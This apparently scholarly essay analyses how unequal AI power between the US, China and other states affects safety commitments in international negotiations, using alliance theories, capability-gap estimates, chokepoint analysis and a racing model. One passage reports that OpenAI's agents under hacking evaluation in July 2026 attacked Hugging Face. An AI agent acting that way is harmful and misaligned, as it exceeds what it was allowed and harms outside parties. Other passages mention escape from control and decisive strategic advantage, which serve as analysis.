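# How unequal power between states shapes safety commitments in international AI negotiations

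## The negotiating states, the kinds of commitment, and the theories to be tested

Since 2023, governments have been negotiating over the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems could help people build weapons or break into computer networks, fail inside a military command, or escape their operators' control. These dangers cross borders, so no state can remove them alone. But the negotiating states are very unequal. American companies build the most capable systems, Chinese companies follow some months behind, and most other countries depend on one or both. Political scientists call a lasting difference of this kind a power asymmetry. They have argued for decades about how it affects cooperation, particularly whether weaker states combine against the strongest one or align with it.

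A safety commitment is a state's promise to other states to reduce dangers from AI. A concession is something the state gives up in the negotiation that it would otherwise have kept or done. A government that promises to do what it already does has made a commitment but conceded nothing, so a long list of signatures is weak evidence of who gave way to whom.

### Who negotiates, and where

The United States is the leader, the state whose developers have the most capable systems. China is the follower, the state with the next most capable systems. Middle powers such as Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India have technical or economic strength but do not lead in advanced AI. The remaining states, which make up most of the United Nations, have little AI industry and bring mainly votes and markets to the negotiations.

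The United States and China negotiate at summits between their presidents and in follow-up talks between officials. Governments and companies also meet at the AI summit series, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each of these summits centers on a joint statement. In the United Nations General Assembly, every member state has one vote. The Assembly has set up a scientific panel on AI and a recurring Global Dialogue on AI governance. Military uses of AI are discussed at a separate conference series, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which began in The Hague in 2023.

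States compete over the venue for talks because it affects how much influence each of them has. In a bilateral summit, a state's influence depends on what it can build or withhold, while in the General Assembly a country with no large data centre has the same vote as the United States. Weaker states therefore have good reason to want the talks there, and the leading state has good reason to want them elsewhere.

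### Four levels of commitment

Commitments differ enormously in what they cost the state that makes them, and four levels cover the range.

A shared principle is the least demanding kind of commitment, because governments only declare that they recognise a danger or endorse an aim and do not have to change anything. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, for example, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause serious harm and that they would work together on the risks.

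An incident channel is a more demanding commitment. Each side agrees to tell the other about AI failures that could harm or alarm it, as in the channel that Washington announced after the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026. Each state has to staff the channel, and using it means admitting a failure to a rival. But the state keeps all its existing capabilities and decides for itself when to report a failure.

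In an exchange of testing practice, governments show one another how they examine models for dangerous abilities. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members launched in San Francisco in November 2024, has run joint tests of this kind. A state that explains its tests also reveals what they miss, and it may reveal something about the models too. This disclosure is probably a greater disadvantage for the state that is ahead, because it has more to show and less to learn.

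The most demanding level is a verified limit, which combines a ceiling on what a state may build or do with verification, the means by which other parties check that it is complying. No agreement between states on AI has reached this level, so the example here comes from nuclear weapons. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each let the other's inspectors in to check.

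The levels matter for testing theories about power because it is much harder to explain why a strong state would accept a verified limit than why it would sign a principle, which almost any theory can accommodate. A theory that explains why a strong state would accept a verified limit therefore gains more support.

### Balancing against the strong, or joining them

The oldest expectation is that power provokes resistance. Kenneth Waltz gave it its standard modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No government stands above states to protect them, so each must look after its own survival, and an overwhelmingly strong state is dangerous to the rest whatever its current intentions. The others respond by balancing against it. *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2005) distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own capabilities, from external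 balancing, in which it pools them with other states in an alliance. Waltz expected states choosing between two coalitions to prefer the weaker. He thought the international system discouraged bandwagoning, or joining the stronger side, because a state that does so may share in a victory but must then live beside a partner that nobody can restrain.

Applied to AI, this would mean middle powers building their own models and data centres, or aligning with China, because the United States is ahead. Some do build their own. But if AI capability were all that counted, Japan ought to lean towards Beijing, and hardly anyone expects it to.

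Stephen Walt's amendment, published first in a 1985 article and then as a book in 1987, deals with such cases. Walt argued in *The origins of alliances* that states form alliances to balance threats, and that power is only one part of a threat. The others are geographic proximity, offensive capability and how aggressive a state's intentions appear. A nearby state with a territorial claim can therefore look more dangerous than a stronger one across an ocean. Walt used diplomatic history and a detailed study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979, and found balancing far more common than bandwagoning.

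The ingredients of threat apply unevenly to AI. Distance hardly protects anyone from a cyberattack, and outsiders can't easily see offensive capability when it sits in a model's parameters. States would then have to rely more on perceived intentions to judge threats. This gives a leading state a reason to show restraint even if nobody can force it to, because a state that looks less dangerous provokes less balancing.

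Walt also redefined bandwagoning as alignment with the source of danger. He later wrote that the vulnerable state "makes asymmetrical concessions to the dominant power" and accepts a subordinate role. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller (1994) objected that this describes capitulation. He argued that states, like people, usually join a bandwagon because they like where it is going. Italy did not declare war on France in 1940 mainly to be safe from Germany, and Stalin entered the war against Japan in 1945 chiefly for the spoils. In Schweller's account, states balance to avoid losses but bandwagon for gain, even when they face no threat.

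If that is right, Walt's count of cases was bound to favour balancing. He looked only at how states responded to a significant external threat, which left out states under no threat and ambitious states that threaten others. Schweller compared this to observing people in a burning house, an image he took from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers. Everyone runs for the exits, so the observer learns little about what they would do on an ordinary day.

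This criticism counts strongly against the claim that balancing "predominates", but less against Walt's theory as an account of how frightened states behave, which Schweller himself thought held up fairly well. Walt's findings also raise a problem for applying the profit motive to AI. He tested whether economic and military aid won the superpowers allies in the Middle East, and concluded that aid had little effect by itself. Offers of chips or cloud access might do no better. But a Cold War government that disliked one superpower's terms could often turn to the other. A government that wants the best AI chips has fewer alternatives, so Walt's result may understate the effect of such offers.

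The dispute over the definition of bandwagoning matters here because the two versions differ on which side makes concessions. In Walt's version, the weak state makes them in order to be left in peace, while in Schweller's the leader offers rewards to attract followers. An observer who sees a small country sign an American-led AI agreement therefore has to ask what the country got in return before calling the signature submission.

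### Soft balancing, and the trouble with recognising it

After the Cold War the United States had no military equal, but the balancing coalition that Waltz's theory predicted did not appear. In 2003 France, Germany, Russia and China refused to endorse the invasion of Iraq at the United Nations, and several scholars saw this as a milder form of balancing. In *Soft Balancing against the United States*, Pape (2005) described states using international institutions, economic statecraft and diplomacy to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies without challenging the American military. He warned that hard balancing could follow if Washington did not change its policies.

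Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, set out three conditions under which states should be expected to use soft balancing. The dominant state's power must worry them without yet threatening their sovereignty. It must supply security or economic public goods that they cannot simply replace. And it must be unable to retaliate easily, because their resistance is either not overt or not military. Vetoes and withheld votes suit these conditions well. They deny the dominant state legitimacy, which has practical uses. Paul points out that the lack of UN approval for the Iraq war led many potential allies to keep their troops at home. But denying legitimacy does not always prevent action. NATO attacked Yugoslavia in 1999 even though Russia and China had kept the Security Council from approving the attack.

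All of Paul's conditions could hold for AI, though the last is the most doubtful. A government that depends on American chips can vote against Washington, but Washington can retaliate through export licences without using force.

Brooks and Wohlforth thought that the idea rested on a failure to consider more ordinary explanations. Other states do obstruct the United States, but they may do so to make money, to deal with a security problem in their own region, because they sincerely think a particular American policy is foolish, or because opposing Washington is popular at home. None of these motives involves fear of American power. They argued that an action counts as balancing only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. Talk about a "multipolar world" proves nothing, since leaders with quite different motives find it useful. Better evidence is whether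 the policy actually shifts power or constrains the strong state, and whether the government will give up something else it values to pursue it.

Of the cases, Iraq is the most damaging to the claim that states resist the United States because they fear its power. France prepared for possible participation in the war, including staff talks about a contingent of 15,000 troops. When it became clear in January 2003 that the United States would invade regardless, France suggested a quiet arrangement: if the Americans and British did not seek a second UN resolution, France would voice disapproval and otherwise stand aside. The United States declined because Tony Blair needed the resolution for domestic reasons. A government that feared American power would hardly have tried to make such a large use of it easier. On this reading, France wanted to keep the Security Council important because its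 veto there gives it a say.

That is bargaining, which goes on everywhere. Its outcome depends on each state's outside option, meaning what it can expect without an agreement, and a state may build up its strength purely to improve that option. Brooks and Wohlforth give the example of European military forces, which many Europeans wanted so that Washington would take them seriously. A national AI programme in a middle power may well have the same purpose. Brooks and Wohlforth suggest distinguishing balancing from bargaining by what a state does when American power and involvement shrink. A balancing state should reduce its efforts, while a state bargaining for influence over common problems has no reason to.

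Paul, He and Wivel (2025) defend the concept in *Soft balancing in the regions*. They define soft balancing as concerted efforts to blunt and delegitimise a threatening policy, which is more than everyday friction. They also extend the concept to middle and small powers and to targets other than the United States. They concede that even after twenty years of research, its own scholars have not settled what counts as soft balancing.

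The concept looks strongest in an older case. *Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long, 2015) studies how Latin American states tried to stop repeated American interventions between 1898 and 1936 by creating international norms against them. These states had good reason to fear the United States directly, so the security motive, which is very hard to find in Paris in 2003, is clear here. They also got results. Paul and colleagues cite the study's finding of a major shift in American policy on intervention from the 1930s into the 1950s. The same literature includes failures, such as the attempts to restrain Japan, Germany and Italy through the League of Nations. Evidently, norms can sometimes restrain a stronger state. For AI, a joint declaration against the leader should not count as soft balancing until its supporters have shown that they will sacrifice something for it.

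### Hedging, and the leader as supplier of rules

Many governments would rather not choose a side, so they hedge, keeping ties with both sides to avoid depending wholly on either. The term "hedging" has no founding text comparable to Waltz's book. It spread through studies of Asian states that traded heavily with China while relying on the United States for security. Hedging can overlap with soft balancing. One study that Paul and colleagues cite describes the Philippines under President Duterte as hedging on its American alliance, and counts that as part of a soft-balancing policy towards China. But a soft balancer wants to restrict what the strong state can do, while a hedger wants to keep its own choices open and may not care much about restricting anyone.

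Hedging differs from indecision because it places burdens on the state that does it. A country that buys cloud services from American firms and also adapts Chinese models has to maintain two systems, and both governments may doubt its loyalty. The theory that states hedge is too easy to confirm, since nearly every state has some dealings with both sides. It can be properly tested only when one side offers good terms in return for exclusivity, which a hedging state should refuse.

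Hegemonic stability theory holds that a stable international order depends on a dominant state. Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, argued in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973) that the slump was so deep and long because Britain was no longer able to stabilize the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. Stability required a state that would keep markets open and lend in a crisis. Small states have little reason to help pay for these services because they benefit even if they contribute nothing, but a dominant state gains enough from a stable order to pay for much of it alone. By this logic, the United States should supply rules for AI, along with the testing standards, technical staff and perhaps enforcement that other states lack the means to provide.

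In Kindleberger's own example, the state that was able to lead was unwilling. Such states may be even less willing to lead on AI, where a serious limit would bind the most advanced developers first. Robert Keohane raised a different objection in *After Hegemony* (1984). He argued that once states have rules that make it easier to learn what others are doing, they can keep cooperating after the dominant state declines. He accepted that a leader helps to establish such rules.

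### What each theory predicts for AI talks

These theories come from the study of armies, alliances and trade and include no predictions about AI negotiations, so the predictions below apply their general claims to AI. Ordinary bargaining has its own row because it is the baseline explanation that the other theories must improve on.

| Theory | Who concedes | Who joins whom | What would count against it |
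|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz's balancing | The leader and follower give up no capability that affects their relative position; weaker partners make concessions to one another | Other states build their own AI or side with the follower | Capable states choose deeper dependence on the leader although they have a workable alternative |
| Walt's balance of threat | A leader may restrain itself to look less dangerous; a threatened state without useful allies concedes to the power it fears | Each state sides against the power it finds most threatening, which need not be the strongest | Alignment follows AI capability and ignores perceived threat |
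| Schweller's bandwagoning for profit | The leader pays in chips, models or investment; joiners pay in political support | States that want more than they have join the side they expect to win | Joiners receive nothing that outsiders lack, or remain loyal after the rewards stop |
| Soft balancing, after Pape and Paul | The leader, if lost legitimacy or cooperation makes refusal costly | Weaker states combine in institutions, without a military alliance | The coalition dissolves as soon as its position costs members something they value |
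| Ordinary bargaining, as Brooks and Wohlforth describe it | Either side, issue by issue, depending on its outside option | Coalitions change with the subject | The same states oppose the leader across subjects, pay for doing so, and relax when its power declines |
| Hedging | The hedger makes limited concessions to both sides | It joins neither exclusively | A state accepts exclusive terms from one side although nobody has forced it to |
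| Hegemonic stability | The leader bears most of the cost of the rules; others accept them | Other states join the leader's arrangements | The leader declines to supply rules it could afford, or others create effective rules without it |

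## What power in AI consists of, and how it differs from military and economic power

All of these theories assume that governments can tell which state is stronger, and roughly by how much. This is hard with AI, because power in AI has several parts and the United States and China rank differently on them. To build an advanced model, a developer needs chips, data centres, electricity, money and skilled people. The finished model adds more to a country's power the more capable it is and the more widely companies, government agencies and armed forces use it.

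### Measuring the parts

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. The United States has a very large advantage in compute. In the dataset used for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), about 75 percent of computing performance is in the United States and 15 percent is in China. These shares are rough because the data end in early 2025 and cover perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world total. *The US is winning the AI race*, by the American news outlet SAN, gives a cruder count of nearly 5,500 American data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country has.

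But the gap in results is smaller than the gap in compute. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. About nine months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which Epoch estimates was trained with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one-eightieth as many. Kimi still scored higher on Epoch's capability index, 145 against 139. Training methods had improved in the meantime, and later developers can learn from earlier ones.

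The United States is strong in chip design but much weaker in chip manufacturing. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan. China's main alternative comes from Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions at the time. Kessler's estimate is now old, and the Chinese government is pushing hard to raise output.

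The investment figures look even more lopsided. Private AI investment in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The ratio of 23 to one overstates the gap in national effort, because the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. Even so, Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

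China is well ahead in electricity. According to SAN, China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while the United States added 54. Much of China's new capacity is solar and wind power, which seldom runs at full capacity, so the difference in energy delivered is smaller than ten to one. For now the United States has more data centres, and power supply matters less for that lead than for how quickly each country can add new ones.

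The balance of AI talent is shifting towards China, though the available numbers measure this indirectly. SAN reports, citing Stanford data, that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. That figure covers only new arrivals, not the many who already work there. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, American work made up 64 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's share rose from 33 to 41. China also received 74 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024. Patent counts depend heavily on filing habits, so the citation figures are better evidence.

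The United States still produces more notable AI models than China or South Korea. South Korea's science ministry, which Brookings cites, counted 59 notable American models in 2025, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean. Stanford counted 50 American and 30 Chinese, almost the same ratio between the two countries.

Adoption is the hardest part to compare. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, around 4.5 times as many as Japan. That shows China is good at automating factories, but most industrial robots do not run advanced AI models. Companies also adopt models from other countries. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the American company Cursor built its coding model on top of a Chinese one.

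### The lead in months

The lead is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Because that period lies in the future, analysts measure past lags instead. They take a Chinese model, find the American model that performed about equally well, and count the months between the two releases.

Three organisations supply most of the careful estimates. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, published a detailed comparison of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with its American rivals (CAISI, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking skills. Some of these estimates concern open-weight models, whose developers publish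 the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify the models. Closed models stay on the developer's own systems.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by country | Best American and best Chinese models on Epoch's index, from 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, by openness | Best closed and best open-weight models on the same index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
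| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and earlier American models, on tests in five fields, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own figures, as CAISI reads them | The same model, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed ones, on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

One Epoch figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, and the other compares Chinese models with American ones. These groupings don't match, since American companies release some open-weight models and Chinese companies keep some models closed. The figures also cover different periods. In the spring of 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max on the index, so the best Chinese models were probably open-weight. If so, a comparison by country over those months would have shown a gap closer to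 four months than to the long-run average of seven.

Converting points on the index into months can also mislead. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take nearly seven months, not four. The point gap measures how far ahead the best model is now, while the time gap measures how long ago some model reached the follower's current score. When the leader has just made a jump, the point gap can be large while the time gap is still small.

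The choice of tests matters most, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro it changes the estimated lag from two months to eight. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two non-public ones that DeepSeek could hardly have prepared for. The model came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97 percent against 100 on one competition set. It was much further behind on the two non-public tests, scoring 46 percent against 79 on abstract puzzles and 44 against 78 on programming.

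CAISI combines such results with a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then looks for the earlier American model with the same capability. On its published scale, where 200 points triple the odds of success, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed more than 90 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, so a gap of eight months can make a big difference in practice.

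The non-public tests make CAISI's figure more credible than DeepSeek's. CAISI's claim that the gap is widening is less well supported. The Decoder pointed out that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap, and that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda.

The same lead in AI can look small or large depending on when it is measured. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a US lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, called K3 "a true frontier model" and stressed that Moonshot had far fewer resources than its rivals. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world that month. By September, newer models had pushed it down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes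 technology gap with US* (2026).

K3 also did much worse on the skills that worry governments most. In a joint preliminary test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked models to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The leading models achieved the most serious kind of attack in about 20 cases, and K3 in none. By contrast, Stanford's 2026 report found a performance gap of only 2.7 percent in March and called the American lead "effectively closed". SAN describes a test of this kind, in which users choose the better of two answers. Users asking ordinary questions may see little difference between models that perform very differently on hard tasks.

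AISI's range should also be read with caution. The Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks, but on long simulated attacks it matched only a model from nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by more than seven months on the long attacks, doing worse than a model that was already seven months old. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills.

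Most careful estimates put the American lead over China in general capability at four to nine months. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months and linked it to export controls and a crackdown on copying. These estimates all exclude models that developers have built but not yet shown to outsiders, which a government would want to know about when planning its negotiating position.

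The size of the lead could also change what the parties want from a deal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when states that have capped AI development should loosen the cap. He assumes a lead of about seven months. He argues that with a larger lead, the parties could choose conditions that track the danger more accurately, even if those conditions were harder to verify and had less precedent. This argument depends on his assumption that the leader mainly wants to reduce the risks of AI. A leader that mainly wants to stay ahead might use vague conditions to keep the cap on others.

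### How AI differs from warheads and GDP

| | Advanced AI | Nuclear warheads | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others count it? | They can partly count chips and data centres; capability takes testing, and testers disagree | Yes, if the owner shares data and admits inspectors | Yes, from published accounts, with disputes over method |
| Who owns it? | Mostly private companies | Governments | Households, companies and governments |
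| How long does a lead last? | Months in models, years in chip-making | The American monopoly lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949 | Usually decades |
| How easily does it spread? | Models spread within months, and at once if a developer publishes them; chip-making spreads slowly | Slowly; nine states have warheads after eighty years | Slowly, through investment, trade and education |
| How does a state coerce with it? | It withholds chips, models or cloud services, or uses AI in cyberattacks and war | It threatens destruction, which is hard to believe over small demands | It imposes sanctions and tariffs, or offers aid |
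| Does it endanger its owner? | Yes, in ordinary use and even in testing | Yes, through accident, theft or a mistaken launch | Hardly, though a large economy can import crises |

Governments own their missiles and can promise to dismantle them, but a promise to limit AI mostly concerns what companies will do. To keep that promise, a government needs legal power over those companies, which can lobby against its use. Even a government that has this power may not be able to use it precisely. Brookings recounts that when the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals off two of its models, the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

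For the follower, the most important difference is how AI capabilities spread. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. A limit that bound only American companies would therefore delay the spread of a capability only until a Chinese company published a similar model. AISI describes this interval as time for defenders to prepare. Although China is behind, an offer to restrict what its developers release would thus be valuable in a negotiation. China might give up a lot by making that offer. According to DW, Chinese companies turned to "good enough" open models after American curbs denied them the best chips. Open models can also win users abroad who would otherwise depend on American services.

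Models also spread through distillation, in which a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves the developer much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. The Korea Times reported that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively using distillation to extract capabilities from American models.

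A developer can distil only the abilities that show in the stronger model's answers. The Decoder raised the possibility that this explains why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than in general rankings. The public versions of the American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so there may be few good answers to copy. The evidence is inconclusive. But if distillation accounts for much of China's progress, China's ability to stay close behind the United States depends partly on American developers continuing to advance and to sell access. A limit on American development would then slow China as well, so it would be less dangerous for Washington than the size of the American lead in months suggests.

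Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, describes a rubber-band dynamic in which open models repeatedly catch up. He expects it to last only while copying stays ahead of the defences against it, and sees it as the main way weaker states get advanced AI. These states still need chips to run the models. A ministry can run a published model for a few hundred officials on modest hardware, but serving a whole population takes data centres that many countries lack.

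AI capability is also difficult to see from outside. A satellite can photograph a data centre as it can a missile silo, but the image doesn't show what the chips inside the data centre are training. Because DeepSeek V4 Pro has open weights, CAISI could run the model itself on cloud-based chips and test it at length. Chinese officials can't do the same with a closed American model. The British and American institutes tested American models for hacking skills with safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's cooperation. Washington therefore knows more about China's published models than Beijing knows about America's best ones, and Beijing has to judge the gap partly from what American companies choose to say.

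Even if the two sides agreed to see more, they would still have to decide what to limit, which is difficult because AI has so many uses. A treaty can ban warheads without closing any factories that people want, because a warhead has only one purpose, but the same AI model can write software and help plan a war. Späth reports that an American military system running on Anthropic's Claude helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. Negotiators can try to limit uses, which are hard to check, or training compute, which is easier to check, but a compute limit would restrict civilian models too. Finke notes that better data and algorithms would also keep improving models under such a limit, and the comparison between Grok 3 and Kimi K2 Thinking shows how large that effect can be.

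Finally, more capable AI systems may protect the leader against other states, as a stronger arsenal does, but they may also cause the accident themselves. Nuclear weapons can cause accidents too, but a warhead in storage does not pursue tasks, whereas an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, does so even while its developer is testing it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI's technical report of August confirmed. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face needed considerable effort and the help of open-weight models to fend them off. The state with the most capable systems is likely to meet new failures of this kind first, and other states may suffer from them without having had any say in the risk.

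### Chokepoints and weaponized interdependence

A state can also have power over AI because others depend on something it controls. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how trade can produce this kind of power. Many global networks run through a few hubs, because a hub becomes more useful as more people use it. A state can watch what passes through a hub and cut others off from it if the hub is in its jurisdiction and it has the laws and agencies to make the hub's operator obey. Farrell and Newman call these two powers the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

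Their best-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the American government obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Governments used the same hub for surveillance and for exclusion, without military force.

The AI supply chain has several such hubs. Nvidia designs the leading chips, TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Washington's foreign direct product rules extend its export controls to some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Cloud services could also give Washington the panopticon effect, since a provider can see which customers rent enough chips to train a large model. The same information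 could help check compliance with a limit set by a safety agreement.

Yet the United States does not own most of these hubs. Brookings lists lithography, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory among the American industry's purchases from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Those suppliers could in principle withhold them, though Brookings advises against using them as leverage. American control over chips therefore depends partly on allies' cooperation, and negotiators who ignore this will overestimate it.

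China's strongest hub is in minerals. The International Energy Agency estimates that China refines about 90 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, and China also produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium. Manufacturers need such materials for motors, robots, electronics and chip-making equipment. Beijing can stop exports through a licensing system, which meets the second requirement of Farrell and Newman's theory. China can therefore coerce other states even though it is behind in AI models. Its chokepoint is in one respect broader than the American one, because a shortage of rare earths would hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers as well as AI companies.

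Chokepoint power tends to weaken with use, because each cut-off gives the target a reason to find another supplier or produce the goods itself. But new refineries and chip factories take years to build, while one AI model leads another by only a few months. Späth argues that no state outside the United States and China can realistically secure every layer of AI production for itself, however much it spends. Such a state can still choose which dependencies to accept and negotiate their terms.

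### Does the best model decide, or the widest use?

How much a lead of several months is worth depends on how technology turns into power. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that being able to adopt a new way of fighting is often more important than inventing it. Adoption takes money and an organisation willing to change. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the United States and Japan made fuller use of it in the Second World War. Horowitz applied the argument to AI in a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He compared AI to the combustion engine or electricity, which have many uses. He expected any military lead to be short if the important advances came from commercial companies and spread with their products.

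Jeffrey Ding makes a similar case for economic power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the countries that rose furthest in the industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology through the whole economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in some new science-based industries, particularly chemicals, but the United States overtook the other powers because it had many ordinary mechanical engineers who could bring new machine methods to one industry after another. Ding argues that this process takes decades and depends more on broad technical training than on a few brilliant laboratories. He has also argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. If he is right, a lead of months in AI models matters little, and the American advantage may be larger than that lead suggests. However, China's use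 of robots is evidence that its weakness at spreading technology does not extend to its factories.

The opposing view is that the first state to build sufficiently capable AI could gain an advantage that nobody can reverse. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to allow complete world domination. The argument depends on AI systems being able to do AI research. The leader's better systems would then produce improved ones faster than the follower's could, and a lead of a few months would widen. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that even a short lead could then decide a military conflict. He compared it to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology quickly defeated a large Iraqi army.

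The historical cases can't rule this out, because carriers and machine tools did not design their successors. The evidence so far is mixed. The Decoder notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models are speeding up their research, so one condition for the feedback is partly present. But it is present on both sides, and the follower can also copy the leader. The best score on Epoch's index has risen in a straight line since late 2024, which does not look like a runaway process, although this is weak evidence because the index's scale is arbitrary. A lead that kept growing across several independent measures would be a clearer sign of a runaway process, but CAISI and Artificial Analysis disagree on whether the lead has grown at all.

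Even a real monopoly may give a state less power than it appears to. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it could not use that position to prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. Defenders of the decisive-advantage view can reply that a superintelligent system would be useful for far more than bombing, and could sabotage a rival's programme without open war. This is fair, but it assumes capabilities that no government has yet demonstrated.

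Späth tries to reconcile the two positions by describing two separate contests. He thinks the best models are decisive for the United States and China, while other states can get sufficient AI without building them. The quick spread of open-weight models is good support for his claim about other states, but he largely assumes the decisive-advantage view in his claim about the United States and China.

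A government's view on this will affect what it regards as a concession. If Ding is right, the leader gives up little by accepting a ceiling on the most capable models, as long as its companies can keep spreading the models they already have. If Bostrom is right, accepting the same ceiling might mean giving up world supremacy or preventing a rival from reaching it, and neither side would risk a mistake that gave the other a few months' lead.

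## Whether a lead makes a state more careful without any agreement

A lead of a few months might be useful for safety. A developer seven months ahead of its rival could spend three of them testing and securing its next model and still finish first. Two developers that are level have no such margin, so each will be tempted to skip tests. If this is right, a leader can restrain itself without any agreement because it has time to spare. Americans have an obvious reason to like this argument, because it implies that people who want safer AI should also want the United States to stay well ahead.

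### How a gap buys safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that team. A team with *e* = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

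Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher by Δ. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, *s*, so overtaking earns it at most *s* − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will hold back as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that won't lead the follower to overtake, which is *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*.

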